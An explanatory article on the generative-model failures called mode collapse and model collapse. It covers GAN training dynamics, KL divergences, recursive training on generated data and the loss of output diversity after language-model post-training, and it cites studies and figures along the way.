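# The different failures called mode collapse and model collapse

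## The two names and the basic ideas behind them

Researchers use the names "mode collapse" and "model collapse" for at least four failures of generative models, the machine-learning systems that learn from examples and produce new images, text or sound of the same kind. The failures have different causes, but each makes the output less varied, or less like real examples, than it should be.

### Four cases

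A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs two neural networks: a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. *GANs with Variational Entropy Regularizers* (2020) shows a GAN that learned from handwritten digits from 0 to 9 but then drew mostly 1s, 7s and 9s. In a harder test, each image combines three digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN design produced only 99 of them in *PacGAN* (2017). Network size matters a good deal in this test, and reasonably large networks produced all 1,000 combinations in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016).

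The next case is OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002. When users asked it "Are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same reply every time, to the effect that the question has no single answer. When they asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. OpenAI's davinci model, which lacked the extra training in following instructions, picked numbers fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42.

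A repetition loop is another kind of failure. For example, a small language model continues a paragraph, and at each step the software picks the most likely next word. After a few sentences, the model repeats a sentence it has already written and keeps repeating it until it reaches the length limit.

The last case occurs across a series of models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and so on. They gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model wrote about revival architecture and perpendicular churches, but the model at generation nine wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

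Of these systems, only the church-tower models learned from another model's output. A reader can tell that the looping paragraph is broken from that paragraph alone, but would need to see more than one of the replies about bugs to notice anything wrong.

### A distribution with five outcomes

In probability, a distribution is a list of possible outcomes with the chance of each. Suppose people asked to name a pet say dog 40% of the time, cat 30%, fish 20%, rabbit 8% and tortoise 2%.

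Strictly, a mode is a peak of the distribution, and the peak here is dog. The tail is the rare outcomes, such as tortoise and perhaps rabbit. Machine-learning papers use "mode" more loosely for any distinct kind of output, so the pets have five modes and the handwritten digits have ten. This loose usage makes "mode collapse" ambiguous, because the phrase can suggest collapse onto the peak or the loss of some of the peaks.

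Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability p by log₂(1/p) and adds the results. For the pets this gives 1.92 bits. Five equally likely answers would give 2.32 bits, and a respondent who always answered "dog" would give zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which outcomes are common, so it would still be 1.92 bits if dog and tortoise swapped probabilities.

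Sampling means drawing outcomes at random according to their probabilities. A sample of 50 draws will contain one tortoise on average, but the chance of getting none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A model that learned only from a sample without tortoises would have no evidence that anyone keeps them. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main way a line of models loses its tails.

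Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities just before sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, dog rises to 54% and tortoise falls to 0.1%. At T = 2, dog falls to 31% and tortoise rises to 7%. As T approaches zero, the probability of dog approaches 100%. Language models apply the setting to each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Temperature never changes how the outcomes rank, and it can't make an outcome possible if its probability is exactly zero.

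The last tool is KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For the data P and a model Q, the forward version is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

and the reverse version, KL(Q‖P), swaps the two. Both are zero when the model matches the data exactly, but they respond to different mistakes. Take a narrow model that answers only "dog" and "cat", in the right ratio of four to three. Its reverse KL is a modest 0.51 bits, while its forward KL is infinite, because it gives no chance at all to fish, rabbits and tortoises. Now take a noisy model that gives the right mixture of pets half the time and gibberish the other half. Its forward KL is 1 bit and its reverse KL is infinite. So a training method that minimises reverse KL, and whose model cannot match the data exactly, may settle on a narrow model that forward KL would rule out.

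### The stages of training a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Pretraining in effect minimises forward KL between the text and the model, so a good base model should name pets with about as much variety as that text does.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers chosen by its developers. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but SFT uses far less data, which is usually more uniform. If every example answer names a dog, for instance, the model will learn to name dogs.

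Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from comparisons. People pick the better of two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training then shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, the reference model. They maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

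where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The trained model comes first in the formula, so this is a reverse KL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of preference pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judgement with a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct.

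Developers combine these stages in different ways and don't always disclose how. So if a finished chatbot's answers vary less than a base model's, post-training probably narrowed them, but the comparison alone doesn't show which stage was responsible.

### From the Helvetica scenario to mode collapse

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GANs, gave the adversarial failure its first name, "the Helvetica scenario". The paper warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator could cause this failure, in which the generator "collapses too many values of z to the same value of x". The name originally described many random inputs, z, producing the same output image, x.

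Within a few years the usual name was mode collapse. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives "the Helvetica scenario" as an alternative and keeps the many-to-one definition. It adds that complete collapse is rare and partial collapse is common, for example when many images share the same colours or show one dog from different angles. Its illustration, however, shows a generator leaving out kinds of data. The data form several separate clusters, and the generator produces only one cluster at a time, moving to another as the discriminator learns to reject the first. By the end of 2017 the term had broadened, and *PacGAN* uses it for lack of diversity in general.

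*An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Huang, Yu and Wang, 2018) uses handwritten digits to distinguish the two problems. A generator may draw one digit perfectly but never draw the other nine, which is called missing modes or mode dropping. Or it may draw all ten digits but each in only one handwriting style, which is called many-to-one collapse or intra-mode collapse. A test that only counts how many different digits appear would miss the second problem.

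Researchers were also applying the name to text by 2017. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (2017) describes an adversarially trained text generator whose "mode collapse" produced "repetitive, low-meaning tokens", which resembles a repetition loop more than a missing digit. *Neural Text Generation* (2018) attributes mode collapse in SeqGAN, a GAN for text, to the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE, which raises the probability of tokens that the discriminator scores highly. This explanation is similar to the later worry about reinforcement learning in chatbots, though SeqGAN still had a discriminator.

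In November 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus extended the term to modern language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which described the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002. The post takes the term from "a common problem that plagues GANs" and first blamed the wrong training method, as janus later acknowledged in a correction. The analogy was between symptoms, since text-davinci-002 was not a GAN. GAN researchers compare generated images with real data, whereas janus compared the model's answers with those of a base model.

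People kept using the name anyway. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) uses it for aligned language models. The writer Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* defines it as the loss of creativity or diversity after RLHF or instruction tuning. Gwern still calls this only "analogous to" the broader problem in generative models, which is fair, because the use of the same name did not show that the two were more than analogous.

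### Model collapse, before and after 2023

"Model collapse" in its current sense dates from 2023, when Shumailov and colleagues released the first version of their study of recursive training, which means training each new model wholly or partly on the outputs of earlier ones. They had first called the effect "model dementia" but, according to their post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, dropped that name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. The 2024 *Nature* version defines model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of models. Early on, the models lose the tails of the original distribution. Later, they converge on a distribution that hardly resembles it, often with much less variance.

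The phrase "model collapse" had appeared earlier, in papers unrelated to recursive training. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* stated in 2016 that GANs suffer from "two different types of model collapse", one onto a subset of the modes and one onto a small region within the data distribution. Huang and colleagues wrote of "the model collapse problem" in 2018, in a passage headed "Handling Mode Collapse". The second instance looks like a mistake, since the surrounding text has "mode", and the first may be one too. Two papers don't show that the usage was ever standard, but because of them a search for "model collapse" can turn up the adversarial failure.

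Usage has since become more settled, though not uniform. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) likens a mismatch between real and generated data to mode collapse, and uses "model collapse" only for the growth of that mismatch when further models train on the generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise uses the term for models that get worse as more synthetic data enters their training. But *Context Collapse* (2026) counts at least eight definitions in use and picks two to work with.

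Sources also disagree about how the two terms relate. One widely read encyclopedia account describes model collapse as a mechanism of mode collapse, in which each model learns mainly from its predecessor and tends to be more mode-collapsed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead treat mode collapse as one form of model collapse. One of the eight meanings of model collapse they found in the literature is the disappearance or blurring together of real modes, which they note is "sometimes called 'Mode Collapse'".

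The disagreement arises because the encyclopedia account starts from the symptom, a narrow output, and lists recursive training among its causes, while Schaeffer and colleagues start from recursive training and list the symptoms that researchers have reported. Neither term fully covers the other. The GAN that drew mostly 1s, 7s and 9s had no generated images in its training data. And recursive training can add outputs as well as remove them. The later models of Shumailov and colleagues also produced text that the original model would never have written.

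### Four questions that tell the failures apart

Because the names are unreliable, it is safer to identify a failure by what is being compared, where the narrowing appears, when it arises and what process causes it.

| Failure | What should one compare the output with? | Where does the narrowing show? | When does it arise? | What produces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing modes or many-to-one collapse in a GAN | The real training data | Across many samples from one model | While the generator and discriminator train against each other | The generator gains by making single samples that look real, whether or not they vary |
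| Diversity loss after post-training | The base model's answers to the same prompt | Across several answers to one prompt | During SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning | Training moves probability towards a narrower set of chosen or rewarded answers |
| Repetition loop | Ordinary human text | Within one text | While the model generates the text | Words already on the page make their own repetition more likely |
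| Degradation from recursive training | The original real data | Across generations of models | When a new model trains on its predecessors' output | Errors of sampling and fitting build up from one generation to the next |

The word "generation" in the last row needs some care. A user can repeatedly feed a model's output back into it, for instance by having it rephrase a sentence a hundred times. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies such chains and distinguishes them from model collapse because the model's parameters never change. The mathematics of these chains allows the variety of the sentences to rise.

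Two rows can also apply to one piece of text. The jackrabbit passage came from the ninth generation of a recursive line, and it's also clearly a repetition loop. Repetition occurs in nearly all text generators, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether it was the real cause of the collapse. They reran the experiment with a penalty for repetition. This forced the models to choose less likely continuations, and the models trained on their output did worse. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, doubled compared with the original runs, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

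## Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks

A GAN's generator has no direct access to real images. For each image it produces, it gets a score from the discriminator, along with the direction in which a small change to the image would raise the score. But the score for one image doesn't indicate whether the generator's other images differ from it, which explains much of why GANs lose variety.

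### The game between the two networks

Write G(z) for the generator's output from the random numbers z, and D(x) for the discriminator's score for an image x. The score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that x is real, given that half of the discriminator's inputs are real and half are generated. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes a training step roughly like this:

1. Draw a small batch of real images and a small batch of random inputs, and run the random inputs through the generator.
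2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that real images score higher and generated ones lower.
3. Adjust the generator slightly, so that its images score higher.

In the original version, both networks work on one quantity:

V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average runs over real images and the second over random inputs. The discriminator's updates raise V, and the generator's updates lower it. The goal is the minimax solution, min over G of max over D of V(G, D), which is the generator with the lowest V once the discriminator has made its best reply. If P is the distribution of the real data and Q is that of the generator's output, the best reply is

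D*(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

V is lowest when Q equals P, and the discriminator can then do no better than output ½ for every input. So a GAN that solved the minimax problem would have no missing modes.

Most GANs use a slightly modified objective for the generator. When the discriminator confidently rejects every generated image, the original objective, log(1 − D(G(z))), is almost flat, so the generator gets very little gradient. Goodfellow had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss, and some later blamed it for mode collapse.

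### Why a single output can win

In the minimax problem, the discriminator is optimized against a given generator. If the order is swapped, to max over D of min over G, the generator is instead optimized against a fixed discriminator. The generator's objective is then an average of scores, one for each random input, and each score can be improved separately. The best output for every input is the image that the discriminator scores highest. The solution to this maximin problem therefore sends every random input to one output.

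For example, suppose the real data are half 3s and half 7s, and the discriminator gives 3s a score of 0.6 and 7s a score of 0.5. A generator that draws both equally often averages 0.55, while one that draws only 3s gets 0.6. Once the generator switches to only 3s, the discriminator's best score for a 3, by the formula above, falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and its best score for a 7 rises to 1. After the discriminator adapts, the generator does best by drawing only 7s, and the cycle continues.

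In practice, both networks take small steps side by side, so training follows neither the minimax nor the maximin order. Goodfellow writes that researchers hope this process will behave like minimax but that it often behaves like maximin. He offers the maximin behavior only as a possible cause of mode collapse.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* provides good evidence for this explanation. The tutorial's picture of a generator that moves from cluster to cluster comes from this paper, which used eight clusters arranged in a circle. The researchers then changed the generator's update to account for how the discriminator would respond over its next several steps, which partly restores the minimax order. The new generator quickly spread out over all eight clusters.

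Looking ahead helped less on the harder test with 1,000 combinations of three digits. *PacGAN* reproduces results in which looking ahead ten steps raised the average number of combinations generated from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half the generator's size. So the discriminator's size mattered at least as much as looking ahead.

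### Judging several samples at once

*PacGAN* keeps the generator and the loss as they are but has the discriminator judge several samples together. The samples in a set are either all real or all generated, and the whole set gets one score. The analysis rests on a definition of mode collapse. P and Q exhibit (ε, δ)-mode collapse, for 0 ≤ ε < δ ≤ 1, if there is some set of outputs S for which

P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε.

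A GAN exhibits (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of possible samples makes up at least a share δ of the real data but at most a share ε of the generator's output. For example, if a tenth of the real digits are 4s, a GAN that never generates a 4 exhibits (0, 0.1)-mode collapse.

The paper's example uses numbers between 0 and 1, with P uniform over the whole interval. The generator Q1 is uniform from 0.2 to 1, and the generator Q2 has density 0.6 on the lower half of the interval and 1.4 on the upper half. Q1 exhibits (0, 0.2)-mode collapse because it never produces numbers below 0.2. At the same δ, Q2 exhibits only (0.12, 0.2)-mode collapse, because any fifth of the interval gets at least 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of Q2's output.

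If a discriminator classifies one number at a time, its accuracy can't show which generator is worse. Its best possible accuracy depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between P(S) and Q(S) for any set S. For Q1, the gap is largest on the missing fifth, where it is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. For Q2, it is largest on the lower half, where it is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The best possible discriminator would therefore be right 60% of the time against either generator.

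When samples are drawn in pairs, Q1 is farther than Q2 from the real distribution. A real pair includes at least one number below 0.2 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whereas a pair from Q1 never does, so the distance rises to 0.36. No outcome rules out Q2 in this way. The best clue is that both numbers fall in the upper half, which happens for 0.7² = 49% of pairs from Q2 and 25% of real ones, a distance of 0.24. The best discriminator is therefore right 68% of the time against Q1 but only 62% against Q2, so a generator does better by moving from Q1 to Q2.

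This argument assumes an ideal discriminator and simple right-or-wrong scoring, which real GANs don't have. But packing also worked in practice. The table gives average results from *PacGAN* for 25 clusters of points arranged in a grid and for the 1,000 digit combinations.

| Samples judged together | Clusters found, out of 25 | Digit combinations, larger networks | Digit combinations, small networks, discriminator ¼ of generator's size | Digit combinations, small networks, discriminator ½ of generator's size |
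|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 1,000 | 601 | 867 |
| 4 | 24.8 | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

(The 99 combinations in the previous section come from an earlier paper's run of the same design as the larger networks here.)

The few parameters that packing adds to the discriminator probably don't explain the gain, because varying the discriminator's size about tenfold on the grid made little difference. The added variety came with little loss of quality. With four samples judged together, 94% of the generated points lay close to a cluster centre, compared with 95% for the ordinary GAN.

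Another approach is to have the discriminator compare each generated image with a real one. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might help. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just across it. Scoring each generated image relative to a real one keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't succeed by putting all its images in one place.

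The researchers tested this "relativistic" loss on the digit combinations, together with two penalties that keep the discriminator's scores from changing too steeply around real and generated images. The relativistic GAN produced all 1,000 combinations. A classic GAN with the same penalties also trained stably but produced only 693, so stable training is not enough to prevent missing modes. With the penalty on real images alone, both GANs broke down early in training.

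### Missing modes and many-to-one collapse

A count of digit combinations can't show whether all the 7s look alike. *PacGAN* notes that missing modes and many-to-one collapse can each occur without the other, and that most papers fail to distinguish them. Its own experiments count only missing modes, but its definition is broader because S can be any set of outputs, including 7s in a particular handwriting.

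Narrow variety within a kind is harder to measure when the data aren't divided into clear classes. In *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied GANs that generate faces and vehicles. They used a recognition network to judge whether two images showed the same individual, then looked for identities that appeared unusually often. They found that narrow variety was still widespread in the leading GANs of the time.

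*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) argues that the two failures respond to different regularisers, which are extra terms in training that discourage unwanted solutions. The paper's regulariser adds a network that takes a generated image and picks out which of the random inputs in the batch produced it. The generator is trained to make this task easier. The task is impossible if many inputs lead to nearly the same image, so this training pushes the generator to make its outputs distinguishable.

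The clearest test used points spread evenly around a ring, where there are no separate modes to miss. The researchers measured recall, roughly whether the generator's range reaches the real points, and coverage, the share of real points with generated ones close by. A standard gradient penalty raised recall from 0.75 to 0.95 but coverage only from 0.34 to 0.37. The pairing regulariser raised recall to 0.96 and coverage to 0.85.

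In another test, with separate clusters, the researchers reported that the gradient penalty let the generator reach every cluster but left its points bunched up, whereas pairing spread the points out but missed one cluster. Yet pairing alone raised recall to 0.49, and the penalty alone only to 0.27, so these figures don't clearly show that one regulariser fixes missing modes and the other fixes many-to-one collapse. The two worked much better together, with a recall of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.86. Lin and colleagues also tried the relativistic loss on toy data and found that many-to-one collapse persisted.

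On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, without data augmentation (the common practice of training on altered copies of the images), pairing raised coverage from 0.64 to 0.73 while recall stayed at 0.42. With augmentation, pairing raised coverage only from 0.780 to 0.784. Lin and colleagues think augmentation masks the underlying problem, but it may have solved most of it, at least for these photographs.

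A model without a discriminator can also lose variety within each mode. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* describes a diffusion model (which generates images by removing noise step by step) that lost variety within each kind of handwritten digit. The paper also calls this mode collapse, but traces it to a network architecture that didn't suit the data. Unrolling or packing wouldn't help, because the model has no discriminator.

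### The divergence explanation

For years, many researchers had a different explanation for how GANs behave, based on the quantity that they minimise. If one puts the ideal discriminator D* into V, the result is, apart from a constant, twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M is a half-and-half mixture of P and Q. M covers everything that either distribution covers, so this divergence never exceeds 1 bit. Forward KL, by contrast, has no upper limit.

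This seemed to fit what people saw. Variational autoencoders, a rival type of image generator, were trained with an objective close to forward KL and produced blurry images, while GANs produced sharp images of fewer kinds. Huszár suggested in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that reverse KL might be the better objective for images that look good, and noted that adversarial training tended to produce appealing ones. Goodfellow had believed that the Jensen-Shannon divergence made GANs' images sharp, and others commonly blamed that divergence for mode collapse.

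The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives two reasons for abandoning this view. One is experimental. Researchers can adjust the loss so that a GAN approximately minimises forward KL, which should rule out missing modes, but these GANs still produce sharp images and tend to settle on a small number of modes.

The other reason is that minimising reverse KL should lead a generator to produce as many modes as its network can represent, whereas GANs often produce far fewer. For example, a generator that reproduces 99 of 1,000 equally common digit combinations perfectly and omits the rest has a reverse KL of log₂(1000/99), or 3.3 bits. This would fall to 1 bit with 500 combinations and to zero with all 1,000. Goodfellow concluded that the cause was "a defect in the training procedure" rather than the choice of divergence.

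The packing experiments support his view. The larger generator network produced 79 combinations with an ordinary discriminator and 1,000 with a packed one, so it already had the capacity to produce 1,000. The KL divergence between pairs of independent samples is exactly twice that between single samples, so packing doesn't change how reverse KL ranks generators. If reverse KL alone decided the outcome, packing would not have helped.

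### Surveys that still blamed reverse KL

The explanation survived anyway, in a slightly different form. Wang, She and Ward (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision*, a survey of the field, attribute mode collapse to the non-saturating loss. They rely on a theorem that Arjovsky and Bottou proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). With an ideal discriminator, the generator's update under this loss follows the slope of

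KL(Q‖P) − 2 JS(P, Q).

The Jensen-Shannon term is bounded, so Wang and colleagues reason that the reverse KL term dominates and causes the collapse. They add that changing the architecture can't solve the problem, but redesigning the loss might. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, repeat the derivation and call the problem "inherent within the GAN loss".

Both surveys illustrate the point by fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Under reverse KL, the curve settles on one of them, but a bell curve can only have one peak. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, states the assumption behind this example, which is that the data consist of separate components and the model can copy only one. Copying a component that makes up a share π of the data then gives a reverse KL of log(1/π), which is lowest for the largest component. If the model can copy the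 whole mixture, doing so reduces reverse KL to zero, and this is the case that matters for a generator with spare capacity.

The claim about architecture was already wrong when the surveys appeared. *PacGAN* had increased the number of digit combinations generated from 79 to 1,000 by changing only the discriminator's input layer, while keeping the non-saturating loss. Wang and colleagues themselves credit two new architectures, SAGAN and BigGAN, with producing more diverse images.

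Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) tested the loss more directly in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*. They kept the non-saturating loss throughout and varied the randomness of training. In the least random version, they used batches of 3,200 and gave the generator a fixed set of random inputs, one for each training image. They then measured how far each of 200 training images was from the nearest generated image. On CIFAR-10, the average difference per pixel in this version was 4.9 on a scale of 0 to 255. It was 29 with batches of 50, and 32 with large batches but noise added to the inputs.

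The same loss can give almost complete or poor coverage, depending on how training proceeds. The low-randomness version isn't a remedy, because the generator had largely memorised its training images. The measure also can't fully distinguish a missing image from a badly drawn one.

The surveys are partly right, because the theorem is correct under its assumptions and the loss does penalise missing modes only weakly. *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that the expression above equals 2 KL(M‖P). For the generator with 99 of 1,000 combinations, this is 1.8 bits, compared with 3.3 for reverse KL alone. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the quantity a "softened" reverse KL. This loss strongly penalises output that resembles no real data, but only weakly penalises a generator that rarely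 produces some of the real data.

Goodfellow's second argument also has a gap, because it concerns where reverse KL is lowest, and training may never reach that point. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) finds that, in a model unrelated to GANs, training on reverse KL can settle in a collapsed state even though the model can represent all the modes. So reverse KL could contribute to collapse even when the model has enough capacity. But this explanation is again about how training proceeds, and it gives no reason to expect that changing the architecture would be futile.

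A more basic problem is that real GANs don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Li and Malik (2018) point out in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that the theorem requires an infinitely powerful discriminator and access to the true data distribution. With only a finite set of training images, reverse KL is infinite or undefined for any model that generates new images. They still list reverse KL among several likely causes of missing modes, along with the limited capacity of real discriminators.

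The usual loss seems to penalize missing modes only lightly, but how many the generator misses depends heavily on the discriminator and the training process. The relativistic GAN later showed that the surveys' advice to redesign the loss was reasonable, but their diagnosis would have steered readers away from packing.

### Where adversarial training is still in use

Diffusion models are now used for much of what GANs once did, but research on GANs continues. In *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Barsha and Eberle (2025) still find gaps in the available remedies for mode collapse. Huang and colleagues' relativistic GAN outperformed StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020, on a standard dataset of face images.

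Adversarial training also helps speed up diffusion models, which normally need many steps to make an image. Researchers train a second model to produce a similar image in one step, and often add a discriminator to improve the result. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) measures the benefit with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images match real ones more closely. On CIFAR-10, adding an adversarial loss cut the distance from 4.07 to 2.13 when the rest of training used reverse KL, and from 3.76 to 1.92 with forward KL.

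In this setting the divergence is an explicit choice, and forward KL did best on the small photographs. But on a much larger image collection, its training loss fluctuated more than with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and it ended with a worse distance, 8.70 against 7.45. The researchers suspect that the discriminator estimated the ratio of real to generated images inaccurately.

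## Loss of variety after fine-tuning and preference training

A chatbot has lost variety if its answers differ from each other less than the base model's answers to the same prompts, sampled with the same settings.

The base model is a convenient but imperfect standard for measuring lost variety, because some of its variety consists of mistakes and rambling. The post-training data would often be a worse standard. If the example answers recommend only dogs, a model that learns to do the same has no missing modes in the GAN sense, but it has still lost variety.

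### One prompt and many prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separate two quantities. Let D be any measure that takes a set of texts and returns a score for how varied they are. The researchers sample K answers to each of N prompts and calculate

per-prompt diversity = (1/N) Σ D(the K answers to prompt i),

across-prompt diversity = D(one answer to each of the N prompts).

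Per-prompt diversity falls if a chatbot tells the same joke whenever someone asks for one. Across-prompt diversity falls if its jokes, recipes and condolence letters all start to sound alike. A model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt could still score well on across-prompt diversity if those answers differ enough from one another.

A lower diversity score isn't always a fault. Suppose a base model, asked 16 times for 17 × 24, answers 408 ten times and gives assorted wrong numbers the other six. After post-training it answers 408 every time. Its per-prompt diversity has fallen to zero, but it has lost only wrong answers. Now suppose the post-trained model is asked 16 times for a story about a lighthouse, and every story is about a lonely keeper and a storm. Each may be a good story, but the model no longer tells the other stories that the base model could have told.

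*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which should make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. But the same training can also make legitimate alternatives rare. An average over many prompts mixes the two effects, so a study's choice of prompts matters, as does whether it checks the quality of the answers.

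### How to measure variety

Suppose someone asks which pet suits a small flat. Three possible answers are "A cat suits a small flat best", "For tight quarters, choose a feline", and "A dog suits a small flat best".

The simplest measures count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The cat and feline answers have 13 words in total, of which 11 are distinct. The cat and dog answers have 14, of which 7 are distinct. By this count the first pair is more varied, even though both of its answers recommend a cat. Longer texts repeat more words, so researchers often use expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). EAD divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws of the same length, then averages the result over runs of one to five tokens.

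Semantic measures use sentence embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, where a similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The cat and feline answers should get similar lists, but the cat and dog answers may too, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

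A third kind of measure is based on contradictions between answers. A separate model estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts the other. The score is one minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. It's near 0 when the answers all imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. This measure should detect the disagreement between cat and dog.

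The Vendi score turns the similarities into an effective number of different answers. It equals exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the K × K similarity matrix divided by K. For two identical answers about cats and two identical answers about dogs, with zero similarity between the pairs, the nonzero eigenvalues are ½ and ½, and the score is 2. With three cat answers and one dog answer, they are ¾ and ¼, and the score drops to about 1.75. If the similarities come from sentence embeddings, any flaws in the embeddings also affect the Vendi score, so agreement between the score and the embedding similarities isn't independent confirmation.

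### Who blamed which stage

Kirk and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The drop in variety across summaries of different posts was much smaller. The two models did not differ meaningfully on the contradiction measure in either case.

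As a control, they also drew 16 summaries from the SFT model for each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across posts, these summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. The reward model's preferences alone therefore can't explain why RLHF reduced variety across prompts, and the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed. A stronger KL penalty, which ought to keep the model closer to its SFT version, further reduced variety among outputs for the same prompt.

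This study found that RLHF reduced variety compared with the SFT model. People often cite it as evidence that RLHF makes chatbots less varied than base models, but it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Kirk and colleagues also didn't find the effect in their first tests on general instructions. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, didn't work well on long answers.

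Other researchers attributed the loss of variety to other stages. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing. Dang and colleagues blamed SFT in reasoning tasks, where it improved a model's first attempt but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. O'Mahony and colleagues pointed to the reward step in creative tasks. They distinguished the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and reported that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Their paper is also an example of how loosely the names are used. The conference site lists it as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, while the research group EleutherAI lists it as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

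These studies used different models, data and tasks. Each study's findings could be correct for its own case, and none of the studies could separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

### The Olmo 3 study

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had better material to work with. Olmo 3 is a family of open language models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of post-training, along with the data. The study covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each:

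- The base model.
- Three checkpoints of the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Three checkpoints of the Instruct line, which answers directly. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- Six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

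The Think and Instruct lines both went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including news summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring, so the scores describe only the final answers.

The table shows how semantic diversity, measured with sentence embeddings, changed on average. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

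| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

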